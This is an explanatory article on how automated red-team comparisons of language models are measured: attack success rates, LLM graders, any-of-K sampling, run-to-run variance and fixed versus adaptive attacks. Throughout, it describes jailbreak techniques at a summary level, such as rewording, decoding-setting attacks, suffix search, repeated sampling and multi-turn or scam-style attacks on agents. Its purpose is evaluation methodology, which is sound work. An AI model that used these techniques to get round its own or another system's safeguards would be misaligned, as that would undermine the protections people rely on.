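# Limits of red-team comparisons that use generated attacks, LLM graders and small samples

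## What an automated red-team comparison measures

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. In cybersecurity, according to *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, red teams imitate realistic attacks to learn where a system is vulnerable and what an adversary is likely to want and be able to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* gives the official US definition for AI, which is organised testing for weak points in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with AI developers taking part. The Forum acknowledged that the term lacked a clear meaning for AI. It still covers very different activities, from a few experts probing a chatbot by hand to software sending it hundreds of thousands of attacks.

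An attack on a language model usually starts from a harmful request that the model should refuse, such as a request for help with fraud. This is the base request, and the model under test is the target model. If the target model refuses the base request, the attacker rewords it or builds up to it over several messages until the model answers or the attacker gives up.

Writing attacks by hand is slow, and so is checking the answers. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed practitioners who had turned to classifiers and language models for grading because their datasets were too large for people to check in full. A fully automated comparison uses one language model, the attacker model, to write the attacks and another, the grader (many papers call it a judge), to decide which of them succeeded. The result is an attack success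 rate (ASR), the share of attempts, or of attack goals, that the grader marks as successful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that 66 reported an ASR, 35 used a language model as grader, and 23 did not define harm.

People now also use red-team results to compare products. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranked four leading models by how much an attacker would have to spend to break each one's safeguards reliably. In December, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index combines an adversarial test with four public evaluations. How far a reader can trust such a comparison depends on how the evaluators got from a list of harmful requests to a final percentage.

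### The pipeline

A comparison starts from a list of base requests, usually sorted into harm categories. Nobody can list every harmful request, so the list is a sample, and another list of the same kind would, by chance, have produced a somewhat different score. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) found that the common public lists hold only 100 to 500 requests. Researchers often cut these lists further, to as few as 40 requests, and in many cases leave little or no record of how they chose them. Some requests on the lists are also not really harmful, and others repeat one pattern so closely that a model can look robust merely because its developers trained it on similar text.

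The attacker model then turns each base request into one or more attacks. Language models normally choose each word at random from a weighted set of candidates, so the same attacker model will write different attacks from the same base request on different runs, and one may work where another fails. In many tools, the attacker model also receives the target model's refusal and tries again. One well-known method allows up to 60 tries per request. Two target models can therefore face quite different attacks even when the tester follows the same procedure for both.

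Some attacks also drop out at this stage because attacker models sometimes refuse to carry them out. According to Strands Agents' *Scoring attacks*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing AI agents, the software counts such an attack as errored and leaves it out of the attack success rate (ASR), unless a breach had already occurred. This is reasonable, but if the attacker model refuses mostly the worst requests, the remaining attacks are milder than the original list.

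The target model's answer is another random draw, so an identical attack can succeed once and fail the next time. The target's settings also affect the result, and their effect does not average out over repeated attempts. Beyer and colleagues ran one attack method against one Llama model under several setups that a careful researcher might choose. The ASR was between 71% and 85% when the model had its system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and fell to 47% without it. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), researchers at Cisco roughly halved the success rate of multi-message attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast by switching on its reasoning mode.

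The grader then reads the answers. In the Strands Agents toolkit, it scores each attack from 0 to 1, with fixed reference points: 0 for a refusal, 0.3 if the target engaged or revealed something useful without committing the violation, 0.7 for harmful content with minor hedging, and 1 for complete success. A cutoff determines whether the attack counts as a breach. The default is 0.3, so partial engagement counts unless the user raises the cutoff. The developers deliberately set it low to catch near-misses, but a reader who sees only the final percentage cannot tell which cutoff the tester used. Graders also misread answers, and Wan and colleagues found that two graders given identical answers disagreed about which of two models was weaker.

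A second round of grading can correct some of the first grader's errors. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), which used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, had a panel of three grader models re-examine every apparent success and decide by majority vote. Such a panel can remove false successes but can't recover real ones that the first grader missed, because it reviews only the apparent successes.

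Finally, the tester counts the successes, divides to get an "attack success rate", and usually breaks the result down by category, which gives one cell for each model in each category. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that published rates generally give the share of attack goals that the attacker met, not the share of attacks that succeeded, as the name suggests, and that a goal that gets fifty tries is easier to meet than a goal that gets one.

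### One published run

In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) tested Meta's Llama Scout with software from their company, Dreadnode. They started from 68 attack goals covering harmful content, fairness and bias. Kimi K2 was both the attacker model and the grader. The software combined three types of attack with several ways of rewording the request, and ran 674 attacks comprising 7,727 trials in about three hours.

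Dheekonda and colleagues report a headline attack success rate of 85% for Llama Scout, but their outcome counts give a lower rate. Of the 674 attacks, 401 (59.5%) were full jailbreaks, 20 were partial and 253 were refused. Full and partial jailbreaks together make up only 62.5%. The paper also counts 573 "findings" in four severity bands, and these equal 85% of the attacks. The top three bands hold 421 findings, exactly the number of full and partial jailbreaks combined. The headline rate therefore most likely includes the 152 findings in the lowest band, which the outcome count treats as refusals. Someone who saw this 85% next to 60% for another model, tested with another tool, would have no way of knowing that the whole gap might come from how successes were counted.

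The 674 attacks have 68 different harmful aims, about ten attacks for each, so they cover a much narrower range than 674 unrelated requests would.

### Estimates, noise and bias

The ASR on those 674 attacks matters mainly as an estimate of how the model would fare against other attacks of that kind. In a red-team test, the quantity being estimated, which statisticians call the estimand, is the true success rate. This is the rate that a perfect grader would find over all attacks of the kind under study.

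NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. One score can estimate either, but with different margins of error. In red teaming, a tester could likewise ask how often a model complies with the hundred base requests on a list, or how often it complies with harmful requests like them. Most readers of a safety comparison surely want to know the second. That estimate has a wider margin of error because the list is itself a sample, and NIST notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

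An estimate differs from its estimand partly because of random noise, which changes from one run to the next. A lucky rewording of an attack or an unusual answer from the target can add noise. Noise tends to average out over more attacks. If the attacks are independent, using four times as many halves the typical random error.

Running more attacks reduces random error but not bias. Suppose a model's true attack success rate (ASR) is 10%, and the grader catches every real success but also marks one in twenty failed attacks as successful. The expected ASR is then 10% plus a twentieth of the remaining 90%, or 14.5%. Results from tests with 100 attacks will scatter around 14.5%, and the result from a test with 100,000 attacks will be almost exactly 14.5%. If anything, the larger test is more misleading, because its narrow margin of error excludes the true rate.

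The same stage of the pipeline can add random or systematic error, depending on how the tester works. Drawing ten fraud requests at random from a large pool adds noise. If one person makes up all ten, the requests share that person's blind spots, and ten more by the same author probably will too.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues, a group at Microsoft, combined these statistical ideas with measurement theory from the social sciences to work out when two ASRs can be meaningfully compared. They begin with a hypothetical clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on standard care. The claim that more of the treated patients survived is descriptive, and it is true of the people in the trial regardless of what else is true. The claim that future patients would also survive more often is inferential, and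 it needs at least a test of whether chance could have produced the gap. The claim that the new treatment is better is evaluative, and it needs more than a significance test. It also needs a reason to think that three-year survival captures what "better" should mean, given side effects, cost and access.

If one model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 65% and another has an ASR of 40%, the second model had the lower rate in that test. Calling it safer is an evaluative claim, which first requires the inference that the difference extends beyond the attacks tested.

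To make the inferential claim precise, a tester has to say what the estimand is. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a probabilistic threat model, which has three components:

- success criteria $s$, which define exactly which answers count as undesirable;
- a goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$, which fixes the kinds of base request that matter and how often each kind comes up;
- conditions $\mathcal{C}$, which cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints.

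With one try per base request, the true success rate is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[s(L(P);P) = 1\right]$$

where $P$ is a base request from the distribution and $L(P)$ is the target model's answer to the attack built on it. What the tester can actually compute is

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(L(P_i);P_i)$$

The comparison uses $n$ listed requests in place of the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and the grader $J$ in place of the criteria $s$, and either substitution can introduce error.

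The threat model also affects what a comparison measures. A criterion can be precise and still worthless, and Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of calling an answer undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Changing the attack conditions can also change how models rank. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. Help Net Security reported that Anthropic's Claude models did best on single messages, with attack success rates (ASRs) in the low single digits, but their ASRs rose to between 11% and 16% in conversation. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high ASR on single messages, but its conversational ASR, about 8%, was the lowest of all 15. These results don't contradict each other because they belong to different threat models, so a buyer has to decide which kind of attacker to worry about.

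Under the framework, a meaningful comparison of ASRs requires conceptual coherence and measurement validity. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands are worth comparing. Red-team papers fail this condition when they compare a rate that allows one attempt with a rate that allows hundreds. This is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one, which medical researchers would not do.

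Comparisons between harm categories often fail for the same reason. If a model has a higher ASR for adult content than for hate speech, the adult-content requests may have been easier to get answered, and current practice has no principled way to match difficulty across categories. The comparison would make sense if both sets of requests were representative of what real users send. It would then show which kind of misbehaviour is more common in actual use, but not that the model is weaker there in an absolute sense.

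Measurement validity means that each ASR accurately measures its own estimand. Chouldechova and colleagues show how this fails using 160 base requests from a large evaluation by Junjie Chu and colleagues, ten for each of 16 categories taken from AI companies' usage policies. Without any rewording, these requests had ASRs between 31% and 52%, depending on the model. Either the models were very unsafe or many of the requests were not very harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests on political activities with the OpenAI policy that probably applied at the time. Complying with one of them would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly not violations. With only one clear case, the ten requests are almost no use for measuring how often a model breaks the policy. Llama 3, whose answers they also checked, had refused that one.

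Giving every model the same test is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a valid comparison. One model may have seen the published requests in training, and a grader may err more on one model's answers than on another's. Comparing toxic speech in English and French, for example, requires a shared definition but different test materials.

The framework is mostly about bias, and sampling variation is explicitly not its main focus. A test with comparable estimands, well-chosen requests and a perfect grader could still give an imprecise result if it used only ten attacks.

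Much red teaming aims only to find failures and needs none of this apparatus. One confirmed harmful answer shows that the model can produce it, whatever the rate. OpenAI trained the attacker model in *GPT‑Red* (2026) to find vulnerabilities that the company could fix before wider deployment, and a vulnerability is worth fixing even if nobody knows how often it occurs. The requirements of measurement apply once someone turns the number of failures into a score and compares it with another model's.

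### Models A, B and C

A hypothetical comparison has the same design as the published ones but is smaller. It tests models A, B and C with ten attacks in each of ten harm categories, or 100 attacks per model. An attacker model writes the attacks and a grader marks the answers. The grader counts 22 successes against A, 18 against B and 15 against C. In one category, it counts 3 successes out of 10 against A and 1 out of 10 against C.

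These figures accurately describe how the 300 answers were graded. Someone choosing between the models will also want to know whether the figures support broader conclusions, such as that C is the safest, followed by B and then A, or that A is three times as vulnerable as C in that one category.

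## Counting attempts: one try or any of many

Suppose the grader never makes a mistake. A tester with 100 base requests still has to choose how many times to try each one. If each request gets one try, the share of requests that succeed is the one-shot rate. If each gets $K$ tries and one success is enough, the share is the any-of-$K$ rate. Researchers publish both as "attack success rate". They also call the any-of-$K$ rate best-of-$N$, ASR@$K$ or Top-1. Chouldechova and colleagues found another paper that uses "Top-1" differently, for the success rate of the single best attack template.

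### What repetition does to a small probability

Take one base request that succeeds with probability $p$ on each try, and assume that the tries are independent, so the outcome of one has no effect on the others. A single try fails with probability $1-p$. Two tries both fail with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $K$ tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so

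$$\mathbb{P}(\text{at least one success in } K \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

If $p = 0.01$, the attack fails 99 times out of 100. The model is equally likely to give a harmful answer on every try, but the chance of at least one success grows with the number of tries, to 39% over 50 and 98% over 392 ($1 - 0.99^{392} \approx 0.98$).

The expected any-of-$K$ rate for a list of requests is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^K$ over the requests, where $p_i$ is the probability that a single attempt at request $i$ succeeds. Putting the average of the $p_i$ into the formula instead generally gives a higher number, sometimes much higher.

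### 0.89 against 0.31

The figure of 392 tries comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues critiqued. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had proposed an attack that leaves the request alone and changes the decoding settings, which control how a model picks each next word. They drew eight answers under each of 49 settings, so every request got 392 answers from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. One model picked the most harmful-looking answer and another graded it. The attack scored 0.89. Huang's group also ran an older attack that uses a 500-step search to find a string of text to add to the request. They drew a single answer using the final string, and this attack scored 0.31. They concluded that their own method was more effective.

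The 0.89 is essentially the rate at which at least one of 392 answers succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate with a single answer. A request with a 1% chance of success per answer would nearly always count as a success with 392 answers and as a failure with one. The new attack may be better, but comparing these two rates can't establish that. For a fairer test, Chouldechova and colleagues suggest taking 392 of the 500 strings that the older attack produced along the way and counting a request as a success if any of them worked.

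They also reran the decoding experiment with the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but drew 49 answers per request under every setting, which gave a one-shot rate and an any-of-49 rate for each setting. On the 13B model, the average one-shot rate stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures. A higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance of being chosen. The any-of-49 rate, however, rose as the settings allowed more randomness. The pattern was less clear on the smaller 7B model, where the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

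The average can stay flat while the any-of-49 rate rises because the probabilities for individual requests move in opposite directions. At higher temperatures, many requests succeeded less often, while many that had practically never succeeded now did so occasionally. In an invented example, 20 of 100 requests always succeed at a low temperature and the other 80 never do. The one-shot and any-of-49 rates are both 20%, because repeating a request never changes the outcome. At a higher temperature, the 20 requests succeed 80% of the time and the other 80 succeed 5% of the time. The one-shot rate is still 20%, with 16 successes from the first group and 4 from the second. But a request with a 5% chance succeeds at least once in 49 tries about 92% of the time, so the any-of-49 rate rises to 94%.

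### Plain repetition as a baseline

Rewording a request adds nothing if 50 tries at the attack do no better than sending the unaltered request 50 times. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with the 160 base requests from Junjie Chu's evaluation. In that evaluation, the best attack on Llama 2 7B Chat had an any-of-50 rate of 88%, most of the others were below 60%, and the unaltered requests had a one-shot rate of 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each unaltered request 50 times at a temperature of 2.0, 83% succeeded at least once.

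The 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable because the two groups used different graders, although Chouldechova and colleagues expected the graders to agree on most answers. The temperature is another reason for caution, since some of the successes counted in the 83% may be garbled text that the grader accepted. In *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) repeated unaltered requests 1,000 times on the newer Llama 3.1 8B. They found that success peaked near a temperature of 1.0 and fell sharply above that as the answers became incoherent.

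In a later experiment, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 100 times each at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. None had succeeded on a single try. After 100 tries, the success rate was 80% according to the classifier from Huang's group, which Chouldechova and colleagues had also used, 50% according to a language-model grader with more detailed criteria, and 42% according to an informal check by hand. So the 0.83 is probably too high, but even 42% is a large increase from zero for repeating the same requests. An attack with a published any-of-$K$ rate of 60% is much less impressive against that baseline.

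### How success grows with more tries

Repeating a request raises the success rate less than the formula predicts from the average one-try rate. When Beyer and Scholten's group repeated unaltered requests to Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, the success rate was 12% with one try, 31% with ten, 56% with 100 and 71% with 1,000. If every request had the same 12% chance, ten tries would have given 72% and 100 tries almost 100%. The measured rates were lower because some requests succeed easily and others almost never do. Two models with stronger defences reached only 13% and 9% after 1,000 tries.

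*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains this pattern using data from repeated attacks on leading models with 159 requests. For any single request, the chance that every try has failed falls exponentially with the number of tries, $K$. The average of this chance over all requests typically falls far more slowly, roughly as a power of $K$, because after many tries the remaining failures come from requests with a tiny chance of success on each try. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every request succeeded against it within the number of tries allowed, so no such requests slowed the average, and the attack success rate rose faster than a power law would predict.

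This regularity makes forecasting possible. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the per-request probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. If $R_K$ is the any-of-$K$ rate, then for large $K$

$$1-R_K \approx \frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,K^{-\alpha}$$

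where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests have probabilities very close to zero. If $\alpha$ is 0.4, for example, ten times as many tries cut the share of requests that have never succeeded by a factor of about 2.5.

With 100 tries per request, their best method predicted the any-of-1,000 rate to within 1.7 percentage points on average. A simpler method estimates each $p_i$ from the 100 tries and inserts it into $1-(1-p_i)^K$. Its predictions were off by 12 points on average and nearly always too low. If a request has no successes in 100 tries, its estimated $p_i$ is zero, so its predicted success rate is zero for any $K$. The fitted $\alpha$ and $\beta$ apply only to one combination of request list, attack, target model and grader, so a tester can't reuse them for another model.

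In some tests, repetition adds little. Feng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *V³AST-Bench*, ran AI coding agents four times on each of 212 risky tasks and used code, not a language model, to check whether the harm had occurred. The attack success rate rose from 46% with one run to 55% with four. If every task had the same 46% chance on each run, four runs would have given over 90%, so the attacks mostly succeeded on the same tasks each time.

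### Two models can change places

The any-of-$K$ rate depends on how the probabilities are spread across requests, so which of two models ranks higher can depend on $K$. In an invented example with 100 requests, model X has a 90% chance of answering each of 20 requests on any one try and never answers the other 80. Model Y has a 5% chance of answering each of the 100.

| Tries per request | Model X | Model Y |
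|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5% |
| 5 | 20% | 23% |
| 10 | 20% | 40% |
| 50 | 20% | 92% |

Model Y looks more than three times as safe on a single try, but the order changes at the fifth try, and by 50 tries Model Y looks far worse.

Beyer and Scholten's group found a milder reversal in real models. They used 100 requests from the public HarmBench list and an attack that searches for text to add to each request. With one answer per request, the attack succeeded on 25% of requests against Gemma 3 1B and 32% against Llama 3.1 8B. With 50 answers per request, it succeeded on 73% against Gemma and 65% against Llama. The reversal remained after they corrected for the grader's false positives. But the gaps were only seven or eight requests out of 100, and only this one of the five attack methods they tried clearly reversed the order. The result is some evidence that a reversal can happen, but weaker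 evidence that it usually does.

The ranking of attack methods can also change with the number of attempts. In the forecasting study, Feng and colleagues compared two methods against GPT-4.1-mini. One makes random changes to letters and capitalisation, and the other uses a model trained to write text that gets past refusals. The random changes had a lower success rate on a single try but had overtaken the trained model by the fifteenth. At 1,000 tries, their success rate was 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model.

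### Which threat each rate describes

The one-shot rate suits cases where a person asks once and leaves, or where the provider closes an attacker's account after one attempt. A provider can also use it to estimate the total number of harmful answers. If 1,000 people each send one request from the list, model X will give about 180 harmful answers and model Y about 50.

The any-of-$K$ rate applies to an attacker who keeps trying to get one particular thing. With 50 tries at a request picked at random from the list, that attacker gets a harmful answer 92% of the time from model Y and 20% from model X. The right rate to use depends on which kind of misuse concerns the buyer. A buyer who worries about casual misuse should prefer Y, and one who worries about persistent attackers should prefer X.

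Using a large $K$ means assuming that the attacker has the resources for that many tries, that nobody stops them, and that they recognise a success when they see one. The last assumption is doubtful if the answer is a set of technical instructions that the attacker cannot check. In their paper on the weaknesses of safety evaluations, Beyer and colleagues add that many simple tries may take an attacker less time and money than one carefully built attack, but a provider can more easily notice and block hundreds of near-identical requests. Every extra try also gives an imperfect grader another chance to mark a failure as a success.

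### Attempt budgets and early stopping

Published attacks allow very different numbers of tries. Some search for hundreds of steps and then draw one answer, while others draw up to 10,000. Suppose a tester gives one model ten tries per request and an identical model 50. If each try has a 2% chance of success on every request, the first model would score 18% and the second 64%. The number of tries can differ by accident, for instance when a slow service hits a time limit or the attacker model refuses to continue. Beyer's evaluation paper recommends fixing either the budget or the success rate. FAR.AI's cost-based leaderboard is close to the second option.

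A count of "50 tries" can mean several things. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) divides its tries into $N$ rewordings of a request and $M$ answers to each. Fifty answers to one rewording and one answer to each of fifty rewordings both make 50 tries, but they may not succeed equally often, because drawing more answers does not help if the one rewording can never work.

Some repeated tries are nearly identical to earlier ones. In one part of the experiments in *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), the attack always produced the same text for a given request, and the target model ran at a temperature of zero with a fixed random seed. The hundred tries differed only through small irregularities in how the system processed requests in batches. The paper recommends dividing the number of distinct answers to each request by the number of tries. A result near 1 means that almost every answer was different.

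An attacker model that learns from refusals breaks the independence assumption. The any-of-$K$ rate still has a clear meaning, but $1-(1-p)^K$ no longer gives it, because $p$ changes from one try to the next. The change may be smaller than one would expect. Beyer and Scholten's group examined five attacks that refine their text step by step, and only two consistently produced better text as they went on. Much of the others' apparent progress came from having more tries.

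Attacks that get the same number of answers can also use different amounts of computation. In the same study, one step of refinement took between 35 and 392 times as much computation as drawing one more answer. Nguyen and colleagues compared two attacks on the open model Vicuna. One attack places the request in a fictional scenario and originally got one answer per request. The other rewrites the request repeatedly and originally got up to 25. The rewriting attack led 64% to 32%. When both could use at most five answers, the fictional scenario led 66% to 16%. However, the rewriting attack had also gone from five separate searches to one, so the smaller budget may not explain the whole reversal. They also did not repeat the experiment to see how much the rates vary between runs.

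Most testers stop trying a request once it succeeds. This saves money and leaves the any-of-$K$ rate unchanged, since further tries could not alter the result, but it distorts the share of tries that succeed. Suppose that half of 100 requests always succeed, half never do, and each gets up to ten tries. The easy half use one try each and the hard half use ten, for a total of 550 tries and 50 successes. Only 9% of tries succeed, although the one-shot rate is 50%. A tester who wants the one-shot rate from such data should use only the first try at each request.

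The most informative result is a curve that shows the success rate at several values of $K$. A tester who runs all the tries without stopping early can calculate it exactly from the stored results, as long as the tries are independent. If a request succeeded in $c$ of $M$ tries, the chance that a random selection of $K$ of them contains a success is

$$1-\binom{M-c}{K}\Big/\binom{M}{K}$$

With two successes in 50 tries, for example, the chance of at least one success in 10 tries is 36%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the values of $K$ before the test, so that nobody can pick the most favorable one afterwards, and stating what happens after an early success. Nguyen and colleagues would also plot the unaltered requests with the same number of tries.

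The same questions apply to the category in which the grader counted three successes against model A and one against model C. If the ten attacks used ten different base requests, the one-shot rates are 30% and 10%. If they were ten tries at a single request, both models gave a harmful answer to it at least once, so their any-of-10 rates are the same.

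## Why the attacks differ from run to run

If the tester repeats the whole comparison with the same base requests, target models and settings, Model A will probably not score exactly 22 out of 100 again. It may score 17 or 28. One run can't show how much the score varies, because it gives only one of the many scores the procedure could have produced.

### Where the randomness comes from

Attacks vary even when the target stays the same, because the attacker model samples its outputs. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) covers 400 runs in which language models tried to break into a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-4o-mini fully succeeded in 56% of its 100 runs and took 98 different routes across them. The paper recommends at least 30 runs for each combination of model and target.

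An attacker model that reads the target's replies adds more variation. If the target refuses in one run and gives a partial answer in another, the attacker model will take the two conversations in different directions, and after ten messages they may have little in common. Some attacker models also apply what they learned from one base request to the next, so an early lucky success can change every later attack in the run.

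Scores would vary even if every run used identical attacks, because the target samples its responses. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 unaltered harmful requests to four small open models, five times each at every temperature tested. At temperature 1.0, 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model, got more than one label (refusal, partial answer or full answer) across the five tries. Many of these changes cancel out in the overall rate for 876 requests, but in a cell of ten attacks, a single change moves the rate by ten percentage points.

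A tester can separate these sources of variation by repeating only part of the pipeline. Sending a stored set of attacks again shows how much the scores vary because of the target's sampling. Having the attacker model write new attacks without seeing any replies adds variation from its own sampling, and a full adaptive run also adds variation from how it reacts to the target's replies. Grading the same stored answers again shows any randomness in the grader.

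Some variation between runs remains even without an attacker. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten identical runs of AI agents on ordinary tasks. The best and worst runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart, depending on the model and settings.

### Temperature zero

Testers often set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose the most likely next word, but the same input can still give different outputs. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate words are almost equally likely, the difference in rounding can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer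 then follows from a different word. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of whether models refuse. Some software prevents it, but that software is slower.

Even at temperature zero, between 5% and 12% of the requests in Larsen's experiment changed label over five tries. At least 9 of the 81 changes for Qwen 2.5, one of the models tested, came from the grader alone. In a test of commercial models, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each at temperature zero. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave identical answers 98.5% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 58.5% of the time.

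A tester can't set the temperature to zero on some models. According to Anthropic's migration guide, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 return an error if a user sets any temperature other than the default.

Even if the target model always gave the same answer to the same prompt, it would face different attacks in each run as long as the attacker model sampled its words. Making both models repeatable would make every run the same, but that run would be only one of many possible runs, and a trivial change to the attacker model's instructions could produce a different one. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, points out that lowering the temperature can change the expected score, whereas averaging repeated answers does not. If customers will use a model at its default temperature, an average over several runs at that temperature is more informative for them than one run at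 temperature zero.

### Between-run and within-run error

The error in a score has two parts. Imagine that a run could contain an unlimited number of attacks, and let $P$ be its success rate. $P$ differs from one run to the next if the attacks in a run have something in common, such as a strategy that the attacker model settled on early. With $n$ attacks in a run, the law of total variance gives

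$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(P)}_{\text{between runs}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}[P(1-P)]}{n}}_{\text{within a run}}$$

Model A had 22 successes in 100 attacks, so a standard calculation from one run gives a within-run standard error of about $\sqrt{0.22 \times 0.78/100}$, or 4.1 percentage points. If the true rate also varies between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of a single run's score is $\sqrt{4.1^2 + 5^2}$, or 6.5 points, because variances add. Averaging three independent runs divides this by $\sqrt{3}$, reducing it to 3.7 points.

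More attacks in the same run shrink only the within-run part:

| Design | Total attacks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One run of 100 | 100 | 6.5 |
| One run of 300 | 300 | 5.5 |
| One run of 1,000 | 1,000 | 5.2 |
| Three runs of 100 | 300 | 3.7 |
| Ten runs of 100 | 1,000 | 2.1 |

With these numbers, three runs of 100 attacks are more precise than one run of any size, because the error of a single run cannot fall below 5 points. A comparison between two models includes the error from both. If model C's rate also varies by 5 points between runs, the standard error of the difference between A and C is about 8.9 points with one run each, which is larger than the observed difference of 7 points.

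The between-run spread of 5 points is an assumption, and the real figure depends on the design of the test. If the attacker model starts from scratch for every attack and nothing else links the attacks, the between-run spread is zero and the whole error is 4.1 points. But a correlation of only about 0.015 between the outcomes of any two attacks in a run would produce a between-run spread of 5 points.

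*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reports an extreme example, in which three runs of 36,864 attacks each had success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. With that many attacks, the within-run error is only about 0.2 points, so almost all of the difference is between runs. However, both the attacker model and the target were learning during these runs, so each run tested different models. Runs against an unchanging target should normally differ less. *Divide and Inject* (2026) tested two adaptive attack methods against four models, with three repeats of each test. The standard deviations across repeats were between 0.7 and 5.8 points, and the same method had the higher average against all four models.

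A confidence interval from a single run doesn't account for variation between runs. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) notes that its own intervals have this limit, since they describe variation across harmful requests within one run. The paper tested each version of its training method only once, so differences between the versions may be due to variation between runs.

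Repeating a run with the same 100 base requests doesn't reduce the error from the choice of requests, which Wang calls data noise. If half of model A's within-run variance comes from some requests being easier than others, three runs on one list give a standard error of 4.4 points for the rate on similar requests in general. With a new sample of requests for each run, it would be 3.7 points.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

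A tester can avoid some of this variation by writing the attacks once and sending the same texts to every model, then comparing the models attack by attack. Wang compares this to an exam. If one student scores 50% on this year's paper and another scored 60% on last year's, last year's paper may have been easier. Giving both students the same paper rules out that explanation.

The variance of the difference between two models' scores is

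$$\mathrm{Var}(A-C) = \mathrm{Var}(A) + \mathrm{Var}(C) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(A,C)$$

so pairing helps when attacks that work on one model also tend to work on the other. Suppose that models A and C received the same 100 attacks, and that 12 attacks succeeded against both, 10 against A only and 3 against C only. The standard error of the 7-point difference, leaving aside any between-run variation, is 3.5 points. With separate sets of attacks it would be 5.5. In Wang's example from a programming test with 164 questions, two models need to differ by about 11 points for a significant result without pairing, but by only 2 to 4 points with pairing and averaging over repeated answers. Wang measured ordinary benchmarks, where models tend to fail the same questions. Attacks that exploit one model's particular weakness will give less benefit.

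A fixed set repeats the same attacks in every run, but those attacks are still one random sample of what the attacker model could generate. If the tester had generated another set, it might have contained more attacks of a kind that happens to work on model C. The tester would need several independently generated sets to see this, because sending the same set again can't show it.

Fixed attacks also become a less useful test once developers have trained their models on them. A list will also exaggerate model A's weakness relative to B and C if the tester developed the attacks against A and kept those that worked. Some of those attacks will have worked only by luck. Monteuuis and colleagues describe an attack that had already succeeded against a model but worked in only five of ten further attempts. The tester should therefore send the final list to A again instead of reusing its results from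 development. A fairer list would come from attacks developed against a model outside the comparison, or in equal numbers against each model in it.

Adaptive attacks don't go stale, and they are more realistic because a determined attacker will change tactics after a refusal. But each model then faces a different test. A model may score well because it is robust or because its refusals gave the attacker model little information to use. The attacker model may also be better at manipulating some targets than others. Using the same base requests for every model keeps some of the benefit of pairing, although the attacks built on them differ.

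Many tests combine the two designs. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scammers could talk AI agents into sending money or revealing passwords. People wrote 320 fixed scenarios, including what the attacker knows and asks for, and GPT-5.4 conducted each conversation, adapting to the agent's replies. GPT-5.4 was also one of the models under test, and He and colleagues acknowledge that another attacker model could give different results. The agent built on Qwen3-8B fell for 84.3% of the human-written scenarios but only 31.3% of those from the best of three language models, so a test that relied on generated scenarios would have made it look much safer.

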